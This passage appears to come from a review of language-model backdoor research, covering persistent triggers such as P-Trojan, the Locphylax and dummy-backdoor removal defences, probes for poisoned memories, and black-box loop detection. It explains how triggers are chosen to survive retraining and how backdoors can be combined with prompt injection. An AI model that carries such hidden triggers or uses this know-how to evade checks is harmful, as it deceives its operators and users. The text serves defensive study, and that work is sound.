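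BadEdit's results show a weakness in the persistence ratio. Cui and colleagues report nearly perfect persistence for BadEdit, but its ASR on the two larger models was close to 50% throughout. The other three attacks aimed for a fixed refusal, which a clean model would hardly ever give to a film review. BadEdit kept its original setup, where the target is apparently one of two sentiment labels, so a trigger with no effect would score about 50% before and after any training. Its high persistence may therefore reflect chance rather than a surviving backdoor. Subtracting the no-attack baseline from both ASRs would avoid this problem, although the ratio would still mean little when the backdoor barely worked at release.

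P-Trojan chooses its trigger so that training on the clean task and training on the backdoor push the model in similar directions. For a small training step, the reasoning is roughly

Change in backdoor loss ≈ −η · (g_c · g_b)

where g_c and g_b are the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses, and η is the learning rate. If their product is positive, a step that improves the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. Cui and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.60 between the gradients for P-Trojan and 0.20 for an ordinary trigger, on a scale from −1 to 1. The formula can't be the whole explanation, because 0.20 is also positive and the ordinary backdoor still weakened. They took the gradients at the model's final layer, not over all its parameters, so the measurement is only a proxy.

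The near-perfect results also depended on the victim's training data. Leaving the clean reviews out of the last stage lowered P-Trojan's ASR on the 1.5B model from 100% to 67%, and accuracy on reviews from 87.8% to 80.8%. Training on clean data to preserve an old skill may therefore also preserve the backdoor attached to it.

After all the training, the 1.5B model with the P-Trojan backdoor solved only 41.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 58.9% for a model that never had a backdoor, although Cui and colleagues say that P-Trojan preserves clean accuracy. When the two training stages were reversed, it solved 58.2% and the ASR was still 98%, so the order of training may have caused the loss. The other two models showed no such loss. All three models have at most 1.5 billion parameters. The ASRs are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 test inputs, and with that many, a measured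 ASR of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 96%.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

A defender who knew the trigger could train the model to answer normally when it appears. If the trigger is unknown, the defender can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then remove that backdoor with the same kind of training. If the model handles both triggers with some of the same internal mechanisms, removing the known backdoor should weaken the unknown one too.

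Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) call their version Locphylax in *Backdoor Collapse*. The defender first teaches the suspect model two new triggers with a harmless fixed response. An extra loss term pulls the model's final-layer representations of the two triggers together. Lin and colleagues observed that the attacker's trigger tends to join the same cluster, and that the defender's response overwrites the attacker's. The defender then trains the model to give normal answers to the triggered inputs.

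The tests covered three models, each with three kinds of trigger (a word, a phrase and a long passage). The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Treatment | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Locphylax | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The last row averages 4.41%, the figure given in the paper's summary. All nine results come from film reviews, with a backdoor that adds one harmless word to the start of the answer, although the summary calls the figure an average "across multiple benchmarks". For backdoors planted by weight editing or by reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues report ASRs between 0% and 8.25%. Locphylax didn't reduce average clean accuracy on any of the three models.

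Clean fine-tuning was far less effective here than in Cui and colleagues' experiments. On Llama 3, the phrase trigger still worked every time afterwards. The models here are several times larger and the training differed, so a result from one setup is weak evidence of whether cleaning will work in another.

Tests on the attention heads of one Qwen model give some support to the idea that the backdoors merge. Disabling a single head in the most important layers cut the original backdoor's ASR by 40% on average before the defender planted new triggers, and by 94% afterwards. A low ASR shows only that the model has stopped giving the attacker's response, and Lin and colleagues don't report how accurately the treated models answer when the attacker's trigger is present.

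*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single known backdoor with the same kind of target behaviour as the attack. In most of the tests, the attacker's trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. The defender trains the model to do the same after a "dummy" trigger, then trains it to refuse when that trigger appears. A developer can add the dummy examples during the original training, and someone who receives a finished model can add them afterwards.

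To check whether different backdoors share a mechanism, Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger t changes the activations h at layer ℓ:

TAC(t) = average of [ h(x ⊕ t) − h(x) ] over the inputs x

In the middle and later layers, the trigger-activated changes (TAC) for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and those for triggers of different types 0.6 to 0.8. Similar answers could produce similar activations without any shared mechanism, so the researchers also compared the backdoors with a jailbreak string, found by search, that led to nearly the same answers. The two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak, though only 16 examples met the conditions for this comparison.

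For finished models from three families, the treatment cut the ASR from 55–93% to 0–7%. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained further on refusals, the ASR for a random string was 57.6% without the dummy and 1.0% with it. The ASR for a Shakespearean style was 87.9% without the dummy and 7.1% with it, and for a sentence structure it was 24.2% without and 2.0% with. Both stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. The treated Mistral models lost about half a point on a ten-point helpfulness scale, while the Llama models gained slightly.

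Some of the starting ASRs may not come from the planted backdoors. Before the defender planted anything, rewriting harmful requests in a biblical style got past these models' refusals 72% to 86% of the time, even in models whose planted trigger was a random string or a sentence structure. The high starting ASR for the Shakespearean trigger may therefore partly reflect a weakness to old-fashioned prose that existed before the attack.

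A mathematics test shows more directly that normal behaviour returned. The backdoor made Llama 3.1 give wrong answers when the attacker's trigger was present, so the model solved 2.0% of problems with the trigger. After the developer's version of the treatment, it solved 70.5% with the trigger and 72.0% without it.

But the defender has to guess the attacker's aim. When the dummy made the model insult the user and the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy left the unknown backdoor with ASRs of 61.6%, 48.5% and 83.8% on the three models. Lin and colleagues say that Locphylax needs no knowledge of the attacker's target, but in their main test both backdoors made the model produce a short fixed phrase, so the targets were alike. Iwahana and colleagues ran each experiment once and didn't test an attacker who designs a backdoor to be unlike any dummy.

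Both methods require some clean data and the right to retrain the model, so a customer of a hosted service can use neither. The dummy method also requires examples of the bad behaviour, which for harmful requests means a set of harmful answers. Fine-Mixing, the strongest alternative on average in Lin and colleagues' table, also requires a clean copy of the original weights, which it blends with the suspect ones.

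### What a defender can inspect

An attack on a frozen model has to keep its rule in the application's prompts, stored documents, agent memories or configuration files, all of which the application's operator can read. The operator has to check the full text that reaches the model, because a hidden file such as a chat template can add instructions after the developer's own prompt. Deleting every copy of the poisoned text completely repairs the system, but the text can be hard to find, since a false memory about a user may look like any other memory.

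Access to the weights also helps a defender detect poisoned text, because the text affects the model's activations. *Hidden in Memory* trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to recognise inputs containing an injection. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, which is the chance that a probe scores a random injected example above a random clean one. A probe trained on one model scored 0.74 to 0.85 on another after the two models' activations were aligned, so a defender would do better to train a new probe for each model.

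Reading a trojaned model's prompts reveals at most the trigger, which may look like ordinary text. A defender who has the weights can examine activations or retrain the model, but comparing the weight file with the developer's published one helps only if it is supposed to be an exact copy. Checking only the prompts or only the weights can also miss part of an attack, because an attacker can use both. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) combined a planted backdoor with prompt injection and compared it with injection alone.

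Many people who download a model can only type prompts and read the answers. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a way for them to detect backdoors. The user sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. Hasan and Hossain hope the text will drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually trigger the backdoor.

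The experiment used six fine-tuned models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and started 20 chains on each. The method exposed a backdoor in 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%), covering five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. On clean versions of the models, the method raised two false alarms, which gives a precision of 23 out of 25, or 92.0%.

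Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, because a keyword check reacted to innocent mentions of surveillance. The backdoored version triggered only one alarm, also for surveillance, in a chain that began by asking what AI is. It is doubtful that this alarm counts as a detection, since the clean version triggered more, so four detections out of six is a safer reading than five. Hasan and Hossain note that stopping after four steps keeps all five detections and removes both false alarms, but they chose that limit after seeing the data.

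The training data is a bigger problem, because 80% of the examples were backdoor samples. When a model receives its own answer as a prompt, it tends to reply as a user would, and most of the user messages in its training set were triggers. Hasan and Hossain give this explanation and say that the method could work much less well at realistic poisoning rates. The backdoors were also easy to recognise because they printed the name of an attack category. Someone who downloaded a model would have more trouble recognising that a slanted opinion or a wrong sum came from a backdoor.

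If backdoors are rare, most of the models flagged would be clean, even if a method kept these detection rates. Suppose one downloaded model in 100 is poisoned, and the check flags five in six poisoned models and one in six clean ones, as it did here with ten-step chains. About 95% of the flagged models would then be clean, so a user would need a further test before accusing a publisher. Six models are too few to estimate either rate well. Some other detectors need only a little more access. BAIT uses the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which anyone running a downloaded model can normally obtain. Hasan and Hossain cite an average AUROC of 0.98 for it over 153 models.
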